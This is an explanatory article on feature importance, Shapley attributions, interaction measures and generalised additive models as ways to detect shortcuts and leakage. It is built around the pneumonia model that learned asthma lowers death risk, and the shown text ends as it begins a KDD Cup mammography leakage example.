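# Surprising Feature Importance and Feature Interactions as Signs of Hidden Model Failure

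## What feature importance and interaction measure, and why surprises matter

Feature importance measures how much a trained model depends on one of its inputs. The model is usually trained by supervised learning, in which a developer collects cases with known answers, such as patient records marked "died" or "survived", and an algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the answer from the recorded facts about a case. Each recorded fact is a feature and each answer is a label. (In neural network research, "feature" can also mean a property that a network has come to represent internally, but here it means an input.) People can read a linear model with five features, but they can't read a thousand decision trees or a network with a billion weights in the same way, so statisticians and computer scientists have built measures of which features, and which combinations of features, drive the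 output.

People use these measures to learn about the world from a model, to decide which measurements are worth paying for, and to find faults in the model. A model can give right answers by relying on a pattern that does not hold outside the data it was trained and tested on. The usual test, on held-out data from the same source, does not reveal this problem, but an expert who notices that the model relies on an unexpected feature can investigate.

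### Why a held-out test cannot expose a shortcut

The usual test of a model is a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside a random part of the collected cases before training and then measures the model's accuracy on them. This catches a model that has only memorised its training cases. It can't reveal a bad rule that happens to work throughout the collected data, because with a random split the training and test cases share the same patterns.

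In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures from the same source, however many, could not distinguish between these rules.

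Location in those pictures is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the task itself. A spurious correlation that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut. Suppose an irrelevant feature matches the label in 95% of the collected cases. A model that uses only this feature will score about 95% both in training and on the held-out test. At a second site, where the feature matches the label half the time, the same model will score 50%.

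*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on models that act on an instruction and a visual scene, gives a formal definition of a shortcut. Let T be the instructed task and Z a visual cue irrelevant to it. The training data offer a shortcut when I(T; Z) > 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. A test that keeps the training pairs of task and cue cannot separate a model that follows T from one that follows Z, so the test must cross the pairs, showing each cue with an instruction for a different task. A model's shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which it attempts the cue's task instead of the instructed one.

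Training may even favour the shortcut, because learning algorithms tend toward simple rules and the unintended rule is often simpler. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. For example, if the training set has only two positive examples, a list of those two can be shorter than the general rule. More data of the same kind does little to fix this, since very large datasets still contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

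The difficulty is older than machine learning. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from animal psychology about rats that ran a maze apparently by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The experimenters investigated because the result did not fit what they knew about rat eyes. They would have had no reason to do so from the maze scores alone.

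Leakage is closely related to the shortcut. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". For a model meant for practical use, this means the training data contain information that nobody will have when the model makes a prediction. For example, a record of a drug that doctors give only after a diagnosis would leak the diagnosis. The held-out cases contain the same record, so the leak raises both the training and test scores.

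Leakage is a common error. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. They then tried to reproduce studies claiming that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In every case, the claimed advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. They add that reading the papers would not have revealed any of these errors.

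### Importance over a whole dataset

The most common measure of importance is permutation importance, which goes back to Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. The idea is to make one feature useless and see how much the model suffers. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, gives the steps. Compute the model's score s on a table of cases (its accuracy, say). Shuffle the column for feature j, so that each case receives some other case's value, and leave the other columns and the model itself alone. Compute the score again. Repeat the shuffle k times and take the average loss:

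importance of j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

The manual demonstrates this with a linear model of diabetes data whose R², the share of variation the model explains, is 0.356 on unseen cases. Shuffling a feature labelled s5 lowers R² by 0.204. Shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176, blood pressure by 0.088 and sex by 0.056.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio, whereas scikit-learn uses a difference. The ratio is the model's expected error with the feature scrambled, divided by its expected error without scrambling. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error.

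Both versions measure how much one particular model relies on a feature, not the value of the feature itself. Another equally accurate model of the same data may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore compute the range of reliance on a feature among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. This range is useful for fault-finding because, if it reaches down to 1 for a suspicious feature, a developer can replace the model with one that does not rely on that feature and lose almost no accuracy.

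A ranking of features also depends on what the importance method measures. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) used two methods to rank the features of a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the existing model performs. The second method removes the feature, retrains the model and measures how much performance is lost because the other features can't replace it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records ranked in the top six under both methods, but in different orders. Correlation between features widens such differences and can make permutation scores too high or too low, as scikit-learn's manual and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) both describe.

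### Attribution and the Shapley value

A patient who wants to know why a model put her risk at 70% learns little from a score averaged over thousands of other people. An attribution splits one single prediction into a contribution from each feature. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this prediction-level interpretation, as against dataset-level interpretation, and note that the same feature can matter a great deal for one case and hardly at all for the next. In symbols, an additive attribution writes the prediction for a case x with m features as a starting value plus one number per feature:

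f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Many sets of numbers satisfy this equation. The Shapley value, which comes from the part of game theory that deals with sharing a joint payoff among players, picks out one. Start with no features present. Add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. Do this for every possible order. The average change is the Shapley value of i. Written as a sum over the sets S of features that can already be present when i arrives, with s the number of features in S:

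φᵢ = Σ [ s! (m − s − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, defend this choice by showing that only Shapley values meet three conditions: they add up to the prediction, give nothing to a missing feature, and never fall when a change to the model makes a feature matter more. Two popular measures for tree models, one of which counts how often the trees split on a feature, fail the last condition, so a feature's score can drop even when the model comes to depend on it more.

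A model needs a value for every input, so measuring importance or interaction requires choosing what replaces an absent feature. This choice changes the scores, sometimes by a lot. Lundberg and colleagues average the model's output over the values that the missing features might take. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses a fixed substitute, such as the feature's average in the training data or, for text, a blank in place of a word.

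### Partial dependence

Importance scores give a size without a shape. A partial dependence curve shows how the output moves as a feature moves. To get one point on the curve for, say, age, set every case in the dataset to age 50, leave everything else about each case as it is, run the model on all of them and average the outputs. Then do the same for 51. For n cases and a value v of feature j:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other features of case i)

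This average is the feature's main effect, meaning its effect with the other features averaged out. If a feature raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half, the curve can come out flat, and a reader will conclude that the feature does nothing. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns of this, and also that the procedure may create absurd cases, such as a person two metres tall who weighs under 50 kilograms. It adds that the curve shows what causes the model's output to change, which need not be what causes anything in the world. This limit applies to every measure discussed here.

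### Interaction

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If f(1,1) is the output with both features present, f(1,0) and f(0,1) the outputs with one of them, and f(0,0) the output with neither, the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two features is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. It is positive when each feature adds more with the other present, and negative when each adds less.

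Consider two models, each with two yes/no features.

| First feature | Second feature | Output of Model A | Output of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| no | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |

To compute Shapley values for a case with both features present, we treat "no" as the absence of a feature and add the features one at a time. In Model A, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output by 0.6. Each feature is first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. In Model B, each feature raises the output by 0.3 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0.3. The attributions are identical, but the interaction is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 in Model A and 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0 in Model B.

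Partial dependence also fails to distinguish the models. If each feature is independently present in half the cases, each curve rises by exactly 0.3 in both models. Using the averaging method to represent absent features instead changes the Shapley values to 0.225 in Model A and 0.15 in Model B. The values now differ, but they don't show that Model A ignores either feature on its own.

Each model could be right for a different disease. But if either symptom alone should raise the risk, Model A is badly wrong about every patient with just one of them, and a clinician who knows this could study the model's attributions for a long time without noticing the error. Intuition is little help in spotting it. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a model of the same type as Model A, in which fever and cough together raised a risk score from an expected 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60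 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split, which is also the Shapley answer.

Ewald and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the label is "yes" exactly when two independent coin flips land differently. Neither coin alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it. A perfect model's partial dependence curve is therefore flat for each coin, and its predictions depend entirely on the interaction between the two.

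With more than two features, the size of an interaction can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages the four-term difference over all sets of other features, much as the Shapley value averages a single feature's effect. Lundberg and colleagues give half of the result to each feature in the pair and subtract that half from the feature's Shapley value. The remainder is the credit due to the feature alone. With "no" as the stand-in, the remainder is 0 in Model A and 0.3 in Model B, so it distinguishes the two models.

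There are several such interaction indices, and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain why in *Faith-Shap*. A few reasonable conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value for individual features, but many indices satisfy the same conditions when they are extended to pairs and larger groups. Each proposed index then adds or drops a condition. For example, the Shapley interaction index drops the requirement that the scores for all single features and groups add up to the prediction. An interaction score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which index was used.

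For a whole dataset there is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Compute the partial dependence on the two features jointly and on each separately, and shift all three to have a mean of zero. Then

H² = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ (PDⱼₖ)²

with both sums running over the cases. This is the fraction of the pair's joint variation that the two separate curves fail to capture. Under the half-and-half assumption above it comes to one third for Model A and 0 for Model B.

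### Three readings of a surprising result

Suppose a doctor looks through a model's scores and finds a feature near the top that should not matter, or two features that interact for no medical reason. The doctor could interpret this in three ways.

The model may have learned a pattern that holds only because of how people collected the data. Shortcuts and leakage are examples. Murdoch and colleagues recount another, in which a model rated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia because asthma patients in its data had received aggressive care. In such cases, the explanation describes the model correctly, but the model is unsafe to use.

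A surprise may also be an artefact of the explanation method. Ewald and colleagues prove this with an example in which a feature x₁ is unrelated to the label, a second feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂. The output is zero for every case that can occur, so x₁ has no influence on any real prediction. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the copies, so the output is no longer always zero, and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3. The permutation importance of x₁ is therefore 2, although the feature is useless and, for practical purposes, unused. The H-statistic has a similar weakness. Its denominator is the total effect of the pair, so two features that barely affect the output can get a very high score, as the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* warns.

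The third possibility is that the model has learned a real pattern that nobody expected. Murdoch and colleagues describe how biologists and statisticians trained random forests on fruit-fly data and extracted the gene interactions they used. These interactions were correct 80% of the time in the fly embryo, and the work also produced candidates for interactions among larger groups of genes. An analyst who dismissed every unfamiliar interaction as a fault would have discarded those candidates.

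The scores alone do not show which reading is right, and a distinction drawn by Murdoch and colleagues helps to explain why. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation fits the model. An artefact is a failure of descriptive accuracy, but a model that relies on a shortcut can have both a high test score and a faithful explanation.

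To rule out an artefact, the analyst can change the suspected feature in the input and check whether the prediction changes as suspected. The altered case must be one that could really occur. Changing x₁ without its copy would create the same kind of unrealistic case as the shuffle did. A positive result shows only what the model does. Friedman and Popescu caution that even a highly accurate model can contain strong interactions that are absent from the process it approximates, if its inputs are highly correlated. To find out whether a pattern comes from the world or from how the data were collected, someone has to examine how the data came about or test the model on data from elsewhere. Testing elsewhere helps only if practices there differ, since a habit that all hospitals share will produce the same pattern at all of them.

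A result can only serve as a warning if it surprises someone, and people differ in what surprises them. In the stars-and-moons example, Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations. A radiologist and a statistician may be surprised by different features in the same ranking. Hindsight can also remove the surprise, because almost any ranking seems reasonable once somebody has thought up an explanation for it. Freedom to choose the method can have the same effect. Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners picked among explanation methods largely on superficial grounds, one of which was whether the output matched their prior intuition, and someone who chooses that way will rarely be surprised by the results.

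Before seeing any scores, the expert should therefore write down which features ought to matter and in which direction, which ought to have no effect, and which pairs ought to interact. For Models A and B, this could be a single sentence, such as "either symptom alone should raise the risk". An interaction of 0.6 with no effect from either symptom alone contradicts that expectation and is a clear warning. If the expectation isn't written down first, someone will find a way to explain the 0.6.

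## Pneumonia risk and the finding that asthma protects patients

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a program that learned rules from hospital records found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others. This rule described the records correctly, and it led a group of researchers to decide against using their most accurate model on patients.

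The group worked on a large project, funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare, to evaluate machine learning in medicine. They wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods, training each model on 9,847 patients and testing it on 4,352 others. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed the records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), and reported that the data came from 78 American hospitals and covered only inpatients. The labels therefore record deaths among patients who received hospital care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk of death without that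 care.

### Why the researchers set the neural network aside

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients described above, their lead was only about 0.02.

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. Suppose a hospital admits every patient whose predicted risk is above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff admits more of the patients who would die, but also more who would survive. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, explain that varying the cutoff traces out the curve, which plots the share of dying patients admitted against the share of survivors admitted. The area under it equals the chance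 that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. If two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and three survivors had 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the model ordered five of the six pairs of a patient who died and a survivor correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Asthmatics in the test records also died less often, so a model raised its AUC by giving them low scores.

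The rule learner was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking the asthma rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They thought it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once, possibly straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients ended up at lower risk than average. Asthmatics probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The 2015 paper's account is less hedged, with asthmatics usually admitted directly to intensive care. How much each explanation contributes matters for any repair, because sending asthmatics home takes away the intensive care but not their habit of seeking help early.

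Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had certainly found it too. They could have confirmed this by flipping the asthma entry in some patients' records and comparing the network's outputs. The team knew several ways to deal with the asthma pattern, such as retraining without asthmatics or deleting the asthma feature. They ruled the networks out because they also worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to send them home.

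The project went forward with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it has one weight per feature, so a person could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. Logistic regression was somewhat less accurate, and accuracy also matters for patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) still called it important to seek the highest possible predictive performance.

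### A model that people can read as a set of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a glass-box model, the generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected label, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability p of death. The link function g turns p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives the points of risk for every value of one feature. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be plotted as a heat map. To make a prediction by hand, a doctor would look up the patient's values on all the graphs, add the points to the baseline and convert the sum back into a probability. For example, a baseline risk of 10% is a score of about −2.2. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least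 one point, which raises the score to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues designed the model in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) and fit it in two stages. The algorithm first learns the single-feature curves by boosting, which adds many small decision trees that each use one feature to correct a little of the remaining error. Current versions cycle through the features so that a strong feature does not get credit for all the predictive information it shares with a weaker one.

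When further corrections stop helping, the algorithm freezes the curves and computes the residuals, the differences between the labels and the predictions. If two features interact, together they will predict part of the residuals. A procedure called FAST checks every pair. It cuts each feature's range at one point, which sorts the cases into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. After trying all the cuts, it ranks the pair by the squared error that remains with the best cuts, lowest first. The algorithm then uses the residuals to learn a heat map for each of the top k pairs.

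Caruana and colleagues chose k by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training data and measuring accuracy on the rest. The final model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features (46 × 45 / 2), so it has 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 features and each of the 10 pairs. The team also trained 100 versions on random resamples of the patients, averaged them, and used the spread between versions to draw error bars.

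FAST can miss real interactions and propose false ones. Lou and colleagues tested it on 10,000 cases from an artificial formula with 11 interacting pairs. It ranked ten of them at the top but placed the eleventh below a pair that did not interact. In harder artificial problems with 100 features, it needed around a million cases to rank pairs well. Correlated features can also cause errors. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ closely tracks x₁, FAST may propose the pair x₂ and x₆. In their test, the false pair's weight shrank quickly during fitting. The pneumonia model had fewer than 10,000 training patients for its 1,035 pairs, so its ten heat maps may not include every interaction in the data.

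The table gives the AUC that Caruana and colleagues measured on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which discharged patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
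| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA2M had the best score for pneumonia and nearly tied for the best on readmission, so choosing the readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy. The heat maps added only 0.0034 to the pneumonia score. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from allowing the single-feature graphs to curve. Researchers now usually train these models with Microsoft's free InterpretML software and call them explainable boosting machines.

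### The other surprises in the pneumonia model

The asthma graph again showed lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and wanted further investigation before removing the terms. In a 2017 account, Caruana added heart disease to the list. The original worry about the neural network therefore seems justified, since the rule learner had found only one of several dangerous patterns.

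Ten years later, Lengerich and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to the same records. After adjusting for the other recorded features, they found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. These effects varied little between types of model, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of the method, but this does not establish why the patients did better.

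The age graph is harder to interpret. Risk stays flat until about 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs quickly, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may be due to retirement, which may have changed people's activity, their insurance and how soon they sought care. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact, since the error bars are wider there. They propose training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists.

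Risk also appears to drop after age 100. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because very few patients were over 95. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest instead that patients who reach 100 may get more aggressive care.

The interaction between age and cancer seemed plausible to Caruana and colleagues. In the heat map, risk among patients with cancer is highest for the youngest and lower for older ones, while risk among patients without cancer rises with age. They attribute the pattern to the difference between childhood and adult cancers, because an 18-year-old with cancer in the data has probably had it since childhood without a cure. Weld and Bansal think that younger patients with cancer are probably critically ill. A doctor could accept either explanation, but no separate test supports either.

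Some patterns came from how hospitals recorded data. For most patients, blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, was recorded as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. The heart-rate graph showed a similar pattern.

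### Repairing a graph

To repair the model, an expert can set the asthma graph to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma adds risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so setting one to zero does not push the predictions up or down overall. Drawing a correct replacement is much harder, because the records contain no asthmatics whom hospitals sent home and so can't be used to estimate how much risk asthma should add. The expert has to choose that number using medical judgement. The held-out test can't be used to check it, because the asthmatics in the test received the same care as those in the training data. A repaired model will probably score slightly worse on that test than the original did.

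Whether the graph needs repair depends on what the model is for. An insurer that wants to set premiums, or to put aside money for survivors' future care, needs to predict who will die given the care that hospitals provide. Asthmatics do have a lower risk of dying under that care, and Caruana says a model that includes this pattern will serve the insurer better. The pattern becomes a shortcut when a doctor uses the model to decide whom to send home.

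In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data before training. He recommends keeping every suspect feature, letting the model "become as biased as it can be", and then editing it. If asthma were missing, the algorithm could still learn part of its effect from correlated features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, and the doctor would have no asthma graph to inspect.

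Editing after training has a weaker version of the same problem. If the wheezing graph already carries part of the asthma effect, setting the asthma graph to zero leaves that part in place. Cycling through the features during training helps reveal a suspicious effect, but it also makes this sharing more likely, so the effect is harder to remove with one edit. An expert would need to examine related graphs together. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) extends importance scores from single terms to groups, which can help show how much related features contribute jointly.

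Weld and Bansal propose adding information instead. If the data recorded whether a patient had recently seen a lung specialist, a retrained model would likely associate the benefit with the specialist visit and asthma with higher risk. A feature recording admission to intensive care might explain the asthma pattern better, but it would be leakage in a model used to decide on admission.

Researchers outside medicine also edit these models. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) applies an explainable boosting machine to satellite images to find overshooting tops, the domes that rise above the strongest thunderstorms, and treats an edit as a local change to the conditions for reporting a detection. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the full model first and then working with an expert to prune or extend it, even if this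 reduces accuracy.

### Why one interaction can have several heat maps

A reader who looks at an interaction's heat map by itself can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that effects can move between a heat map and the single-feature graphs without changing any prediction. Take two yes/no features, a and b, with values 0 and 1, and a model whose output is their product ab. The output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. One way to display this model is with two flat single-feature graphs and a heat map that contains everything. But it is also true that

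ab = 0.25 + 0.5(a − 0.5) + 0.5(b − 0.5) + (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

The right-hand side has a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction:

| a | b | Constant | Effect of a | Effect of b | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

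In the first display neither feature has any effect of its own, and in the second both do. The predictions are identical.

Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by purification, which moves as much as possible out of the heat map. In the map for ab, the rows (a = 0 and a = 1) are 0, 0 and 0, 1, so the row averages are 0 and 0.5. Purification subtracts each average from its row and adds it to the graph for a. The rows are now 0, 0 and −0.5, 0.5, so the column averages are −0.25 and 0.25. Purification subtracts these from the columns and adds them to the graph for b. Every row and column of the map now averages zero. The last step moves the average of the graph for a into the constant, which gives the second display. When some combinations of values are more common than others, the averages are weighted and the procedure may need several rounds.

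Setting the average of each graph to zero, as Caruana and colleagues did, corrects for constants that have moved between graphs, but it does not by itself remove a main effect from a heat map. For example, the map ab − 0.25 averages zero over the four cases and still leaves both single-feature graphs flat. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), on a model of how earthquakes shift the ground sideways, also notes that two models can have the same total but different scores in each term, and uses centring to make the terms agree.

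The purified display also depends on which patients the analyst averages over. If a and b are independent, the main effect of a is 0.5 points when each is present in half the cases but 0.1 points when each is present in a tenth, even though the model is the same. Lengerich and colleagues therefore argue that an analyst should state the data distribution before interpreting any term.

Purification can even hide the fact a doctor most needs. Model A in the previous section predicted a risk of 0.7 for patients with both symptoms and 0.1 for patients with one or neither. Its purified form, with each symptom present in half the cases, gives each symptom a positive main effect. The negative interaction exactly cancels this effect when only one symptom is present, but a doctor who looked only at the single-feature graphs would think that one symptom alone raises the risk. To see what the model predicts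 for a particular kind of patient, the doctor has to add the two single-feature graphs and the heat map together.

The problem occurs with real data. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. Fitting the single-feature graphs first, as GA2M does, leaves less for purification to move from the interactions into those graphs. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age graph but significantly changed the graph for blood urea nitrogen, which had many interactions. The pneumonia model's heat map of age and cancer calls for the same caution, because it describes the total risk of young cancer patients only after the age and cancer graphs are added to it.

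### Equally accurate models with different graphs

Purification gives one display for each fitted model, but another additive model, trained on the same data by a different algorithm, may have quite different graphs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared such algorithms on ten datasets, using models without pairwise interactions. One dataset, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants in Florida and whether they reoffended. On it, a model built from smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while a tree-based model that picked the most useful feature at each step showed none. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.743 and 0.745.

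The second model's predictions may still have reflected race. An algorithm that favours a few strong features can shift the effect of race onto other features that correlate with it. With the pneumonia data, such an algorithm might show a flat graph for asthma while still giving asthmatics low risk scores. Chang and colleagues recommend algorithms that spread effects over many features, such as the explainable boosting machine, because these are more likely to show a bias that someone should investigate.

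They also measured how closely each algorithm recovered the graphs of a known model, which they used to generate new labels for the real patients' features. On the pneumonia data, smooth curves and explainable boosting machines had nearly the same AUC on the real labels, 0.852 and 0.853. But on a scale where the best algorithm gets 100 and the worst gets 0, their lowest scores for recovering the graphs across five ways of generating labels were 3.6 and 40, so accuracy was a poor guide to which graphs to believe. The best method's lowest score was 64.4.

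Tree-based models can learn abrupt jumps where the true relationship is smooth. When Chang and colleagues generated labels from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225. The jumps at 67 and 86 in the age graph could have the same origin. Smooth curves, however, miss real jumps. In an intensive care dataset, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors mostly skip this measurement in healthier patients, so risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. The boosting machine showed this drop, which the smooth curve missed.

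The choice of algorithm therefore affects the fine detail of the age curve much more than it affects the asthma finding, which the rule learner, logistic regression and several later models all reproduced.

### Treatment thresholds and recent tests

Lengerich and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test whether a jump is real. They compare how well the fitted graph explains the outcomes with how well it does after a short straight line replaces the jump:

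T = log P(Y | X, graph with the jump) − log P(Y | X, graph with the straight line)

A large positive T is evidence for the jump, and repeating the calculation on resampled patients gives a confidence interval. A second test checks for places where risk rises to a peak and then falls as a measurement gets worse. Such a peak often means doctors start treating patients aggressively above some threshold. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk falls when creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove, exceeds 5 mg/dL, even though that level indicates advanced kidney failure.

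Lengerich and colleagues could check this explanation against treatment records for intensive care patients at one hospital. In the most recent data, risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and fell above that. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. This is better evidence than the project doctors could offer for asthma, because it shows treatment changing along with the measurement. It is still observational, and the researchers say proving the causal link would take prospective studies.

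Caruana warns in his slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human or policy effects. In the intensive care data, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 faded over the decades, while one at 80 remained. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps at 67 and 86, which are not round numbers but come soon after 65 and 85. The cause of these jumps is still unknown.

Error bars help separate such details from noise, but estimating them by resampling the data and retraining the model many times takes a lot of computing. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the usual sum of trees with a moving average, which lets them derive the uncertainty of single-feature curves mathematically. The asthma effect would pass a test of whether a curve is more than noise, since it is a real pattern in the records.

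Testing on later patients has a similar limit. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* describes an explainable boosting machine that predicts heart damage around the time of surgery, trained on patients from 2014 to 2021 and tested on those from 2022 and 2023. That test cannot reveal a pattern caused by a treatment practice that continued through both periods. Such patterns can last for decades. For example, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, where doctors give more fluids, in all three versions of an intensive care dataset spanning three decades.

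## Hospital records with leaked answers and swapped room labels

Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia records because of how hospitals treated asthmatics. Other misleading patterns come from how people made the records, such as which patients they included or when they filled in a field. Feature importance can expose these faults, because an administrative field near the top of a ranking is hard to explain medically. It helps less when the field looks medically sensible, such as an antibiotic order in a model that predicts infection.

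### A patient number that predicted cancer

In 2008 Siemens Medical Solutions ran the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, and asked entrants to find breast cancer in mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images, called candidates, and described each with 117 numbers. The organisers did not explain what the numbers meant, so entrants could not use medical knowledge to judge whether a model was relying on sensible ones.

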